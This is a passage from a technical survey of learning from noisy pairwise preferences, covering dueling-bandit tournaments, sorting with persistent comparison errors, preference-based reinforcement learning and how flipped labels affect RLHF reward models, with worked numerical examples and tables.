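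A developer who knows that no gap is below 0.1 can use a test that needs far fewer answers. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, describe one that starts with even odds on which option is better and updates them after every answer. If raters pick the better option 60% of the time, each answer for A multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and each answer for B divides them by 1.5. Limiting the risk of error to 1 in 60 requires odds of 59 to 1. Since 1.5 to the tenth power is just under 58, the test continues until one option leads by 11 answers. This takes at most 55 answers on average, about a quarter of the fixed number. The same rule needs fewer answers and makes fewer errors when the gap is wider, and even a tied pair reaches a lead of 11 after 121 answers on average.

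### A knockout tournament

In a knockout with eight options, the best one has to win three matches, so a total risk of 5% allows a risk of 1 in 60 per match. Each match then needs 205 answers, and all seven need 1,435. Mistakes in the other four matches don't affect the result.

Settling all 28 pairs would take about 8,900 answers, because each pair needs 317 when the 5% has to cover 28 possible mistakes. At Lambert's rough price of a dollar per comparison, the knockout saves about $7,400. But only the full set of results would show whether a Condorcet winner exists. If the three leading options form a cycle, a knockout still returns one of them, and which one depends on the draw.

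With more options there are more rounds, so each match has to be more reliable. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) describes a schedule that limits the total number of answers by collecting more per match in later rounds, which have fewer matches. The schedule halves the allowed risk of error in every round. With 1,024 options and gaps of 0.1, it takes about 224,000 answers, compared with 271,000 if every match has the same risk. The difference grows with the number of options, because the average number of answers per match stops growing under this schedule.

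Their algorithm also handles near-ties by accepting any option that loses to the best one by no more than a chosen tolerance. In each round, a slightly worse option may eliminate the best one left. The algorithm allows a smaller loss in each successive round, so that the losses add up to no more than the tolerance. This reasoning requires strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 51% of the time, but A beats C 90% of the time. Small losses in two rounds could then make C the winner, even though it is much worse than A. Wang and Ding cite a 2018 proof that finding an approximately best option can take a number of comparisons proportional to N² if the only assumption is that preferences follow a single ranking.

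### The tree-guided method

Wang and Ding don't assume transitivity. They require a Condorcet winner and no exact ties, and they rearrange the knockout around a starting option, which can be any of the N. With eight options and C as the starting option, the method might run like this:

1. C plays B, and the winner becomes the champion.
2. D plays E, and the winner plays the champion.
3. A, F, G and H hold a small knockout, and the winner plays the champion.

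Each new block is as large as all the previous blocks combined, as in a balanced binary tree viewed from one of its leaves. There are still seven matches.

The method divides the allowed risk in two. One half, 2.5% in this example, is shared equally among the three matches against the champion, at 0.83% each. The other half is shared among the tournaments within blocks in proportion to block size, so the blocks of one, two and four options get 0.36%, 0.71% and 1.43%. Loosening the limit saves more comparisons in a large block, which has more matches, than in a small one. This split keeps the total number of comparisons proportional to N. With equal shares for all blocks, the bound from the analysis would grow by a factor of about log log N.

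Suppose A is the best option, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The order of play affects which of B, C and D is champion when A enters, but A beats all three, so even a wrong result between B and C is harmless. The tournament still ends despite the cycle, because every match eliminates an option. A has to win two matches in its own block and one against the champion, and the proof of reliability depends only on those matches.

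The following table compares the methods for eight options, a risk of 5% and gaps of exactly 0.1.

| Method | Needs to know the smallest gap? | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Settling all 28 pairs | Yes | about 8,900 |
| Knockout with the shrinking band | No | about 6,500 |
| Tree-guided, fixed number per match | Yes | 1,775 |
| Knockout, fixed number per match | Yes | 1,435 |
| Knockout, lead of 11 | Yes | at most 385 on average |
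| Minimum for any reliable method | | 229 on average |

Wang and Ding proved the minimum. To rule out an option, the learner needs about 33 answers from comparisons the option tends to lose, and each comparison counts against only one of the seven losing options.

The tree-guided method takes more answers than a plain knockout, and in Wang and Ding's simulations the difference was 10% to 20%. For both methods, they prove that the expected number of answers, without knowing the gaps, is at most a constant times

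(N/Δ²) × (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ) + 1)

The number of answers needed therefore grows in proportion to N with or without the tree. Wang and Ding justify the extra answers by using the tree as a first stage for several goals.

### Close calls between losers, and between leaders

In this formula, Δ is the smallest gap between any two options, including two bad ones. The method can therefore use most of its answers on a near-tie that doesn't affect the result. In simulations where the best option beat every other one 80% of the time, the number of answers needed grew by a factor of about 4.6 each time the smallest gap between the other options halved.

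If the developer knows that the best option beats every other by a gap of at least g, each test can stop after ln(4/δ)/(2g²) answers and return whichever option is ahead. A test between two nearly tied options may return the wrong one, but that doesn't matter if neither is the best. No gap other than g then affects the number of answers needed. Wang and Ding leave open how a learner could find such a stopping limit itself without losing these guarantees.

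A near-tie between the two leading options is harder to avoid in a knockout, because they may have to play each other. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, avoid it by using comparisons with other options, as in Komiyama and colleagues' example. If a Condorcet winner exists, a clear loss to any option rules out the loser. Suppose A beats B only 51% of the time, but C beats B 90% of the time. At a 5% risk of error, showing that B loses to A takes about 15,000 answers, while showing that it loses to C takes about ten.

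The learner doesn't know about C in advance and has to find it by trying different opponents against B. If only one option in a hundred beats B that clearly, the learner has to try roughly a hundred opponents, but if twenty in a hundred do, it has to try only about five. In each round, the algorithm scores each remaining option partly by its result against the toughest opponent it can find, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. Saad and colleagues prove that any method has to balance searching for tough opponents against confirming the losses, and that none can do much better than this one.

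This saving depends more on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. If every option except A has lost a comparison, A is the only candidate left, even if nobody has checked that it beats B.

### One search for recommendation and regret

A system can also stay in use after it identifies the best option. A food delivery app, for example, might be designed to name a customer's favourite restaurant with 95% confidence and then go on recommending two restaurants at a time. For such cases, Wang and Ding run the tree-guided search once, report the winner, and keep it as the favourite.

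The algorithm then compares the favourite with every other option in turn. Any options that seem to beat it enter a knockout with it, and the winner becomes the favourite. These checks add no weak regret while the favourite is the best option. If the first search picked the wrong option, the next cycle of checks has at least a 97% chance of replacing it with the best one. The allowed risk of a mistake falls by a factor of four in each cycle, which is fast enough to keep the total weak regret finite.

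For strong regret, any comparison between two different options counts as a loss, so continued checking would keep adding regret. If the run has a known length T, the algorithm searches with a 1/(T + 1) risk of choosing the wrong option, then uses only the winner. A wrong choice adds at most T to the regret, so this risk adds less than 1 to the expected regret. If T is unknown, the algorithm alternates between searching and using the winner. The first four searches have risks of 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, and the stretches after them last for 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 rounds. These guarantees hold only on average, since an unlucky search can make the algorithm use a bad option for a very long stretch.

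### Earlier methods

An older approach treats every option as possibly the best until the evidence rules it out. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, add a bonus to each option's share of wins against each rival. The bonus shrinks as the learner compares that pair more often. In round 1,000, an option that has won 40 of 100 comparisons with a rival gets a bonus of about 19 percentage points, so its true share could plausibly be as high as 59%. At the same win rate, this upper estimate would fall below 50% only after about 350 comparisons.

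In each round, the algorithm picks a champion from the options whose optimistic share is at least half against every rival. It then compares the champion with the option that has the highest optimistic share against it. An option's share against itself is exactly half, so when every rival's optimistic share against the champion is below half, the algorithm compares the champion with itself and strong regret temporarily stops growing.

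The method of Zoghi and colleagues needs only a Condorcet winner, whereas two earlier methods, Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, needed preferences to be close to transitive. The regret bound for Beat the Mean includes the seventh power of a number that measures departures from strong stochastic transitivity. In data on 16 search-ranking algorithms, that number was 4.85, and its seventh power is about 63,000. But Zoghi and colleagues' method has no rule for stopping once it reaches a chosen level of confidence. When time runs out, it returns the option that has beaten the most others.

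Winner Stays, the method Chen and Frazier used to keep weak regret finite, is simpler. It scores each option by its wins minus its losses and compares the two options with the highest scores, breaking ties in favour of those it has just compared. The winner of each comparison is then compared with a new option. Once every option has been compared, a new cycle starts with the scores carried over.

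The carried-over scores protect the current favourite, which needs to win only one more comparison than the challenger to win the match. With eight options, the first challenger has to win nine more than the favourite in the second cycle and 17 more in the third. If the best option is the favourite and wins 60% of its comparisons, it has less than a 1% chance of losing the first match of the second cycle. But if a worse option is the favourite, the best one has only about a one in three chance of replacing it when they meet. Wang and Ding's checks treat the favourite and the challenger alike, so a wrong favourite rarely survives a cycle.

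The upper limit on Winner Stays' weak regret grows as N² with the number of options N, or as N log N if the options form a single ranking. In simulations with 256 options and cycles among the losers, Wang and Ding's method finished with less weak regret than Winner Stays. Their method does worse than some others when losers are nearly tied, because it also tries to determine which option in those pairs is better.

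### Making the same choices twice

All these methods use earlier answers to choose the next comparison. If a company repeats a labelling project with new raters, a few different answers early on can change which replies the algorithm compares from then on. The company would then train its reward model on different data, and would struggle to tell whether a change in the model came from the raters' preferences or from chance.

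In *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) design algorithms that avoid this. They call an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs have a probability of at least 1 − ρ of making exactly the same comparisons in the same order. The two runs share the algorithm's random numbers but get independent answers from people with the same preferences.

The algorithms collect answers in batches and round their estimates to a grid whose position is random but the same in both runs. Suppose the grid lines are 10 percentage points apart, and the two runs estimate an option's share of wins at 62% and 63%. There is a 10% chance that a line falls between these estimates. If none does, both runs round to the same value and make the same decision. To lower that chance to 1%, the estimates would have to be within 0.1 percentage points of each other, which takes about 100 times as many answers.

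The number of answers therefore grows with 1/ρ². It also grows with the number of options, because every rounded estimate is another chance for the runs to diverge. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the limit on regret is of the order of

(N²/ρ²) × the sum of 1/Δ over the rivals

apart from logarithmic factors. For ten options and ρ = 10%, N²/ρ² is 10,000. If preferences are only roughly transitive, N² becomes N⁴. Nobody has shown whether so high a price is necessary. Both versions assume a strict ranking of all the options, so they don't allow the cycles that Wang and Ding's method tolerates.

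In one experiment, a language model wrote six kinds of summaries of Wikipedia articles, and another copy of the model judged them as a humanities student who likes long summaries. Of the paired runs, 79.5% matched throughout 30,000 rounds when ρ was set at 25%. Without rounding, 29% matched, and with Beat the Mean none did.

The researchers tuned the margins of error used in the experiment because those in their theorem are far too wide for a run of this length. Under their formula, the algorithm would need more than 100 million answers for each option before it could eliminate any. The result is evidence that rounding works, but the proven guarantee is not yet practical for human labels.

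Two runs can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance if the raters in both projects share a bias towards long replies.

### When repeating a question adds nothing

Every method described so far relies on getting a fresh, independent answer each time a question is repeated. When errors are persistent, the same question always gets the same answer, so repeating it adds no information. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors*, give the example of a project in which one expert judges each pair. Most preference data have the same structure, since developers usually collect one label per pair.

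Suppose each comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong, and repeating it gives the same answer. In a knockout among 128 replies, the best one has to win seven matches, which it will do only 48% of the time. Comparing every pair helps, but no algorithm can be more than 90% reliable at finding the best reply. The two best replies, A and B, each have a 90% chance of beating any of the other 126, so those results can't show which of the two is better. Only the comparison between A and B can, and it has a 10% chance of being wrong.

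The third and fourth replies have the same problem, as do the fifth and sixth, and so on down the list. The chance of ordering all 64 of these pairs correctly is at most 0.9^64, or about 0.1%.

Independent errors are much less of an obstacle. *Approximate Selection with Unreliable Comparisons in Optimal Expected Time* (Huang and Liu, 2022) cites earlier results that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to N log(1/δ) for finding the top item and N log(N/δ) for sorting the whole list correctly. Gu and Xu worked out the exact factor by which errors increase the number of comparisons needed to sort long lists. At an error rate of 10%, sorting takes about 2.3 times as many comparisons as with perfect answers.

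### What a learner can still recover

Persistent errors rule out finding a perfect order, but a good one can still be found. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, look for the order of N items that contradicts the fewest recorded answers. They assume that errors are independent from one pair to another and that every answer is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin. They prove that, with high probability, no item is further from its true position than a constant times log N, and the distances of all the items add up to at most a constant times N. Doubling the length of the list therefore adds only a fixed number of places to the limit on the worst displacement, and the limit on the average displacement stays the same.

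This works because an item ranked far from its correct place would contradict many separate comparisons. If the 5th best reply were ranked 50th, 45 worse replies would be above it. It would probably have won most of its comparisons with them, so moving it back up would remove more contradictions than it created.

Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is extremely hard for arbitrary data. Braverman and Mossel found an algorithm for random errors that inserts one item at a time and rearranges only the items near it, but it was only of theoretical interest. Its running time grows as a power of the number of items. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculate from the original proof that the exponent can be as large as about 270,000 at an error rate of 10%.

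Geissmann and colleagues reach the same accuracy in time proportional to N log N, which is as fast as sorting without errors. Their algorithm starts with a short list and roughly doubles it at each step. To place a new item, it compares the item with many different neighbours, because the errors in those comparisons are independent, whereas repeating a comparison with the same neighbour would not help. After each batch of insertions, it re-sorts the list locally to correct the resulting misplacements. Geissmann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee displacements of a smaller order.

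The 2025 result applies if all pairs have the same error rate and that rate is below 25%. The limit in the 2018 version was about 6%. If some pairs may have no errors, the rate for every other pair must be below one in eleven. Preference labels are unlikely to meet either condition, because raters rarely err on clear pairs and often err on close ones. Braverman and Mossel's earlier result allows error rates to differ between pairs, but it requires the probability of a correct answer to exceed one half by a fixed margin for every pair.

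An approximate order can still help find the best option. If no item is more than ten places from its true position, the best one must be among the first eleven. A developer could collect one label per pair for a large set of replies, keep the top few in the resulting order, and pay for more reliable comparisons among them.

### When other people supply fresh evidence

Those further comparisons have to come from a source that doesn't repeat the original errors. The obvious source is other people, who can outvote one person's persistent mistake. If nine raters each independently misjudge 10% of pairs, their majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, and a knockout becomes reliable again.

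But raters all share some mistakes. Suppose that in 5% of pairs, one reply contains a false claim that no rater can check, and every rater chooses that reply. In the other 95%, each rater errs independently 10% of the time.

| Raters per pair | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 9 | 5.1% |
| 99 | 5.0% |

Adding eight raters removes nearly all of the error that extra raters can remove, so adding ninety more barely helps. Even then, the best of eight options would lose at least one of its three matches about 14% of the time. The shrinking band does not reflect this remaining error. When all the raters agree, the test stops early and reports a clear winner.

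When adding raters doesn't reduce an error, changing the question can help. For example, if a rater tends to pick the reply on the left, randomizing which reply appears there makes the resulting errors average out over repeated comparisons. For the false claim, the developer needs raters who can check it or have time to look it up.

Sorting algorithms have a similar weakness. Braverman and Mossel say their proofs still hold when errors on different pairs are related, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong whatever the other answers were. This condition fails when judges share a taste for long replies, because once a few long, poor replies have beaten short, good ones, the next such comparison will probably go the same way. Comparing a long reply with many neighbours then repeats the error instead of correcting it, and the reply can end up far above its true place.

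## Finding the best strategy when choices have later consequences

The search methods in the previous section work on a list of options that raters can judge directly. But a robot crossing a room, or a chatbot in a long conversation, makes many choices, and each one affects the situations it faces later. The learner then has to find the best policy, though raters see only what happened when the learner followed a policy.

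There are also far too many policies to test one by one. A policy specifies an action for each situation at each step, so even a small problem with six situations, two possible actions and ten steps has 2^60 policies, or about a billion billion.

A good policy can also produce a worse result than a bad one by chance. A single label covers every step of both sequences without showing which steps decided the rater's choice. Researchers call the task of identifying those steps credit assignment.

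The problem is manageable because policies share many parts. Suppose the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and each reward depends only on the situation and the action. With six situations and two actions, there are then only 12 unknown rewards. The learner must also learn which situations follow from which actions, but it can observe that without asking a rater.

### Two plausible worlds

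Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first algorithm for this problem with a regret guarantee. It keeps a record of which situation followed each action, and an estimate of each reward with a measure of its uncertainty. Together these define a probability for every possible world, meaning a complete set of rewards and of rules for what follows what. Each round then has four steps:

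1. Draw two worlds at random according to their current probabilities.
2. Calculate the best policy for each world, working backwards from the last step.
3. Run each policy once and ask the rater which result is better.
4. Update the record with what happened, and the reward estimates with the rater's answer.

Early on, the two worlds usually differ a lot, so the two policies try different things. As evidence builds up, both draws increasingly lead to the same policy, and the algorithm in effect compares its estimated best policy with itself. If the policies have rarely reached some situation, its rewards stay uncertain. Sooner or later a draw will make those rewards high, and the resulting policy will go there.

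Credit assignment happens in the fourth step. For each comparison, let x list how many more times each kind of step occurred in the second sequence than in the first. Let y be 1/2 if the rater preferred the second sequence and −1/2 if the rater preferred the first. In its simplest form, the estimate is

rewards = (I + Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ y x

where I is the identity matrix, which keeps the estimates close to zero until there is evidence to move them.

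For example, suppose a chatbot can apologise, ask a question or give an answer, and that the situation doesn't matter. A rater prefers a conversation with one question and two answers to one with two apologies and one question. Next, the rater prefers a conversation with one apology and two questions to one with two apologies and one question.

| | Apologising | Asking | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
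| Difference in the first comparison | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Estimated rewards after it | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Difference in the second comparison | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated rewards after both | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The first label lowers the estimate for apologies and raises the estimate for answers by the same amount. Asking gets no credit because it occurred once in each conversation. The second label lowers the estimate for apologies further. This lower estimate also helps explain the first label, so answering loses most of its credit.

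The regret guarantee relies on a link between loss and information. For each of the two policies, the squared expected loss in a round is at most SA/2 times the information the round provides about which policy is best, where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. The total information needed is also limited. Singling out one of 2^60 policies takes only 60 bits, so the number of policies affects regret only through its logarithm. Apart from a constant, regret grows like S√(AT log A), where T here counts single steps instead of episodes.

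This guarantee holds only in the long run, once the algorithm has learned how the environment works. It also assumes that the choice probability rises linearly with the difference in total reward, whereas the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out.

In simulations with artificial raters, the algorithm clearly beat an older method that learns from comparisons, and it did almost as well as one that was given the true reward for every step. One test had a small reward that was easy to find and a large one that was hard to reach. Most versions of the algorithm did best on this test when the raters' answers were slightly noisy, because they were more likely to get stuck on the small reward when the answers were almost perfect.

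### Keeping every policy that might be best

A more systematic approach rules out policies only when the evidence against them is clear. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) score each sequence by a weighted sum of known features. A feature can describe the whole sequence, so a second apology can count for more than the first. The best policy may then have to take earlier actions into account.

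After each label, the algorithm estimates the weights and a range of plausible values around them. It keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. From these candidates, it runs the two whose difference in score is most uncertain. Suppose the labels so far show how much raters value speed but not how much they value politeness. The algorithm might then compare a polite policy with a blunt one of similar speed.

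This is called optimism because uncertainty about a policy counts in its favour. It also loses fairly little reward. If politeness were clearly worth a lot, the blunt policy would no longer be a candidate, so the loss in a round can't be much larger than the uncertainty about the candidates. The comparison then reduces that uncertainty. When the learner knows how the environment works, total regret is of the order of d√T, apart from logarithmic factors and a multiplier that depends on the range of rewards. When it doesn't, the regret has further terms that grow with the number of situations and actions.

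Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extend this to raters whose choices don't follow from scores. They assume only that some policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy, and that the function predicting raters' choices comes from a family that isn't too complex. Regret still grows with √T. For linear models, they prove that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly with T or the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors.

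They also consider running n policies at once and comparing every pair of results. For about the same number of runs, this divides the part of the regret that comes from learning preferences by √n. The proof requires a separate comparison for each pair, so it doesn't cover rankings like the ones the InstructGPT raters gave.

Comparing every pair of policies would take too much computation. The small problem with 2^60 policies has more than 10^35 pairs, even without policies that remember earlier steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. Their result shows how few labels a learner could need, but it doesn't provide a practical way to learn from so few. Dueling Posterior Sampling is much easier to run because each round requires solving only two planning problems.

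### Comparing batches of behaviour

Both Dueling Posterior Sampling and *Dueling RL* estimate rewards, and those estimates can be wrong for behaviour unlike anything in the data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) compare actions directly instead. Their algorithm starts with the last step and uses a version of Zoghi and colleagues' dueling-bandit method to find the best action in each situation. It then moves back one step and compares actions there, using the actions it has already chosen for the later steps.

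Raters compare batches of runs instead of single runs because an action that is worse on average can win most single comparisons. Suppose a risky action earns 10 points 10% of the time and 0.9 points otherwise, while a safe action always earns 1 point. The risky action earns 1.81 points on average, but a rater who compares single runs and always picks the better result will choose the safe action 90% of the time. With batches of seven runs, the risky action has the higher average 52% of the time, and with batches of 22, this rises to 90%.

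The proof assumes that the rater always recognises which batch has the higher average. The researchers argue that judging batches shouldn't be much harder than judging single runs, provided the batches aren't too large. This seems optimistic, because a rater who just counted the good runs in each batch would still choose the safe action. The algorithm also keeps separate results for every situation and pair of actions, so it can't apply what it learns in one conversation to a similar one.

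The example also shows that these methods don't all define the best policy in the same way. If the rater always picks the better result, the safe action is best by Chen and colleagues' definition, which counts wins, but the risky one is best by total reward. Noise in the rater's choices can remove this conflict. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula would choose the risky action in 53% of single comparisons, because they would often miss a disadvantage of 0.1 points but almost never miss an advantage of 9.

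### Old comparisons from an imperfect rater

Developers often already have comparisons when they start collecting new ones. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use the existing comparisons to set the initial probabilities in a method similar to Dueling Posterior Sampling. After collecting the new comparisons, the method recommends the best policy for the most probable world. It is designed to make a good final recommendation rather than to keep total loss low during collection.

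The method describes a rater's competence with β, the reliability parameter that Ghosal and colleagues also use, and λ, which measures how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater judges by their own weights, each of which differs from the true weight by a random error with a standard deviation of 1/λ. If the true weight for accuracy is 0.5, a rater with a λ of 1 has a 31% chance of giving accuracy a negative weight, while a rater with a λ of 4 has about a 2% chance.

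A low β causes independent errors, but a low λ makes the rater apply the same wrong weights every time, so the errors persist. A rater with a high β and a low λ would answer repeated questions very consistently and still mislead the learner.

The upper limit on the final policy's loss falls roughly with the square root of the number of new episodes, and it is lower if the old comparisons already point to a good policy. The researchers report that the learner does substantially better when it also knows how competent the rater was. But a developer can't estimate λ from one rater's answers alone, because a rater who consistently applies the wrong weights looks just as competent as one who applies the right ones. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that in RLHF, λ can describe how far one user's preferences are from those of the general population, so a low value might not indicate incompetence.

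### When nearly every answer is the same

The regret bound for *Dueling RL* includes a multiplier, κ, that comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When one sequence is far better than another, almost every rater chooses it, so the answers reveal little about how much better it is. The slope of the curve measures how much the choice probability changes when the difference in reward changes slightly, and κ is the largest value of one divided by this slope.

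| Difference in reward | Choice probability | One divided by the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

To tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 9, a learner would have to distinguish a rate of one surprising answer in about 22,000 from one in about 8,000. In either case, the first 1,000 answers would most likely include no surprising ones. If real raters slipped even 1% of the time, their mistakes would hide the distinction completely.

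Long sequences make this worse. If each step can earn up to one point, the scores of two sequences can differ by as much as the number of steps. Each extra step can then multiply κ by about 2.7. Chen and colleagues' more general bound has the same problem, because its measure of complexity also depends on how much the slope varies when choices follow this formula.

A good learner should rarely need such lopsided comparisons, though. Once both of its options are nearly the best, they differ little, so answers about them are informative. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* to remove the exponential factor from the main term of the regret, but only for single-step problems.

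Their algorithm first picks the option with the highest estimated reward. It then scores each possible opponent by adding the opponent's estimated reward to twice the amount by which the gap between the two options could shrink under another model that still fits the past answers. The opponent with the highest score is chosen. Suppose A has an estimated reward of 3, B has 2.5 and C has 1. Another plausible model puts B ahead of A by 0.2, so the gap could shrink by 0.7 and B scores 2.5 + 1.4 = 3.9. If A's lead over C could shrink only from 2 to 1.2, C scores 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. A itself scores 3 because it has no gap to shrink. The algorithm therefore compares A with B, which has a high estimated reward and might be better than A.

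The proof depends on counting the regret from both options. If both have low regret, their rewards must be similar, so the comparison falls on the steep part of the curve. Low regret on the first option alone wouldn't guarantee this.

For rewards between −B and B that depend linearly on d features, the bound is of the order of

d√(BT) + d²B² × κ²

where κ is now one divided by the slope at a difference of 2B. The first term grows with T but no longer contains an exponential factor. The second term barely grows with T, but it can be enormous. With one feature, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term overtakes the second after about 8,000 rounds if B is 1. If B is 5, this takes about 3 × 10^19 rounds. The result shows that the exponential factor isn't inevitable in the long run, but for large rewards it doesn't guarantee low regret in any realistic project. The algorithm may do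 much better than its bound, although each round requires a difficult search over all plausible models.

Another solution is to measure regret by how often a policy's replies beat those of a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 method for RLHF that avoids the exponential factor this way. By that measure, a policy with a lead of 9 does almost as well as one with a lead of 10, because both win more than 99.9% of the time.

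### Many raters who are all slightly wrong

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also measures regret in win rates against a fixed reference policy. In each of T episodes, the learner runs its current policy once and the reference policy once, and M raters each say which result is better. Each rater's probability of preferring the learner's result may differ from that of a hypothetical ideal rater, but these differences add up to at most ω over the whole run.

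If the learner knows how the environment works, its regret is at most of the order of

√(T/M) + ω

apart from logarithmic factors and the complexity of the problem. The first term comes from random variation in the answers, and extra raters reduce it. The second comes from raters' departures from the ideal. For 10,000 episodes and an ω of 20, the formula gives:

| Raters | √(T/M) | ω | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
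| 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The two terms are equal with 25 raters. Another 75 raters would supply 750,000 more labels but lower the total by only 10.

No algorithm can avoid the second term. Suppose one action beats the reference 50.2% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time, but every rater chooses the winner by tossing a coin. Each rater's error is at most 0.002 per episode, or 20 over 10,000 episodes. However many raters there are, their labels contain no information about which action is better, so on average the learner picks the worse one half the time and loses 10.

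The worst case assumes that all raters err in the same direction. The learner effectively works with the average of their labels, and if their errors differ, this average can be closer to the ideal than any single rater's labels.

A learner that pools the labels and treats them as unbiased can do far worse. Shi and colleagues give a case where its regret is on the order of ω√T, which is 2,000 in this example. This learner allows only for random variation, so it can become confident in a wrong estimate and keep choosing policies that look good because of the bias. Their algorithm gives a label less weight if the comparison was unfamiliar when the raters made it, because there is little other evidence to outweigh a biased answer. It gives all the labels in an episode the same weight, so it doesn't try to identify the worst raters.

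If the learner doesn't know how the environment works, there is another term that grows with √T. Extra raters don't reduce this term, because they all judge the same two sequences and so add no information about what the learner's actions lead to.

A fixed ω is realistic for a temporary problem. If raters misread an instruction and are off by 20 percentage points for 100 episodes, that adds 20 to ω, and the total stops growing once someone corrects the misunderstanding. But a bias that recurs in every episode makes ω grow in proportion to T. With 25 raters who are always off by 5 percentage points, the formula gives:

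| Episodes | √(T/M) | ω | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 50,000 | 0.050 |

The average loss never falls below 0.05, however long the run. Shi and colleagues accept that no algorithm can guarantee that it shrinks to zero in this case. A learner can't solve the problem by avoiding the comparisons where raters are biased, because the limit on ω has to hold for any policies it might choose.

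Not every recurring error is harmful. Randomly reversing 10% of answers leaves the best policy ranked first, but it adds 400 to ω over 10,000 episodes if the true probability is 70%. The bound is far too pessimistic here because ω measures the size of the errors but not their direction.

The warning is justified when errors consistently favour one kind of response. Suppose policy A truly beats the reference 60% of the time and policy B 57%, but B gives longer replies, and raters' preference for length raises its recorded rate to 62%. A learner that does not correct for this bias will settle on B and lower its true win rate by 3 percentage points, losing an expected 300 wins over 10,000 episodes.

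The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M), which keeps regret at the level of the first term as long as the true ω is no larger. For 25 raters and 10,000 episodes, that allows an average deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. A developer would need about 240,000 answers from the ideal rater to check for a deviation that small on even one pair of sequences.

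## What inconsistent labels do to reward models and language models

Regret bounds describe the worst case for idealised learners. Real reward models are neural networks that usually see one label per pair, and the simplest way to test how wrong labels affect them is to flip some on purpose. Wu did this with Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models of two small sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

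The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance. The average score margin between chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halves when 16.3% of labels are flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

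Wu takes this as a warning that accuracy hides the damage. But we would also expect this result from independent errors, because random flips shrink the differences between scores without changing their order, and accuracy depends only on the order. Halving every score wouldn't change which of 64 replies scores highest, and a developer could undo that change's effect on RLHF by also halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

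Changes in how the model orders pairs are a better sign of harm. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, and with 30% flipped it ordered 20% differently. Not all of these differences come from the flips, since any two training runs will order some close pairs differently.

The 32.6% figure for the larger model is probably too high. If a reward model reproduced the recorded choice probabilities exactly, its margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, if not sooner. Wu's figure comes from a curve fitted to only five flip rates, with none between 30% and 50%.

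### Choosing the best of 64 replies

Wu also tested whether reward models trained on flipped labels could still pick good replies. A language model generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and a clean reward model scored the picks. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 above the average reply. Picks by the model trained with 50% of labels flipped were no better than random ones, although that model's own scores for its picks kept rising with more replies to choose from.

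Neither result is surprising, because labels flipped half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores will exceed the highest of two on average, even if the scores are random. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores therefore can't tell real improvement from the effect of choosing among more scores.

The "clean" model also learned from noisy human labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the original labels were wrong. That seems low, because if both groups had the same tastes and made random errors equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% for each. Flipping 16.3% of the labels would then raise the total to about 33%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different tastes, so neither estimate is reliable, but Wu's flip rates clearly understate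 the total noise. The experiment also used a clean reward model to judge the picks, so it measured agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

### Why other experiments found more tolerance

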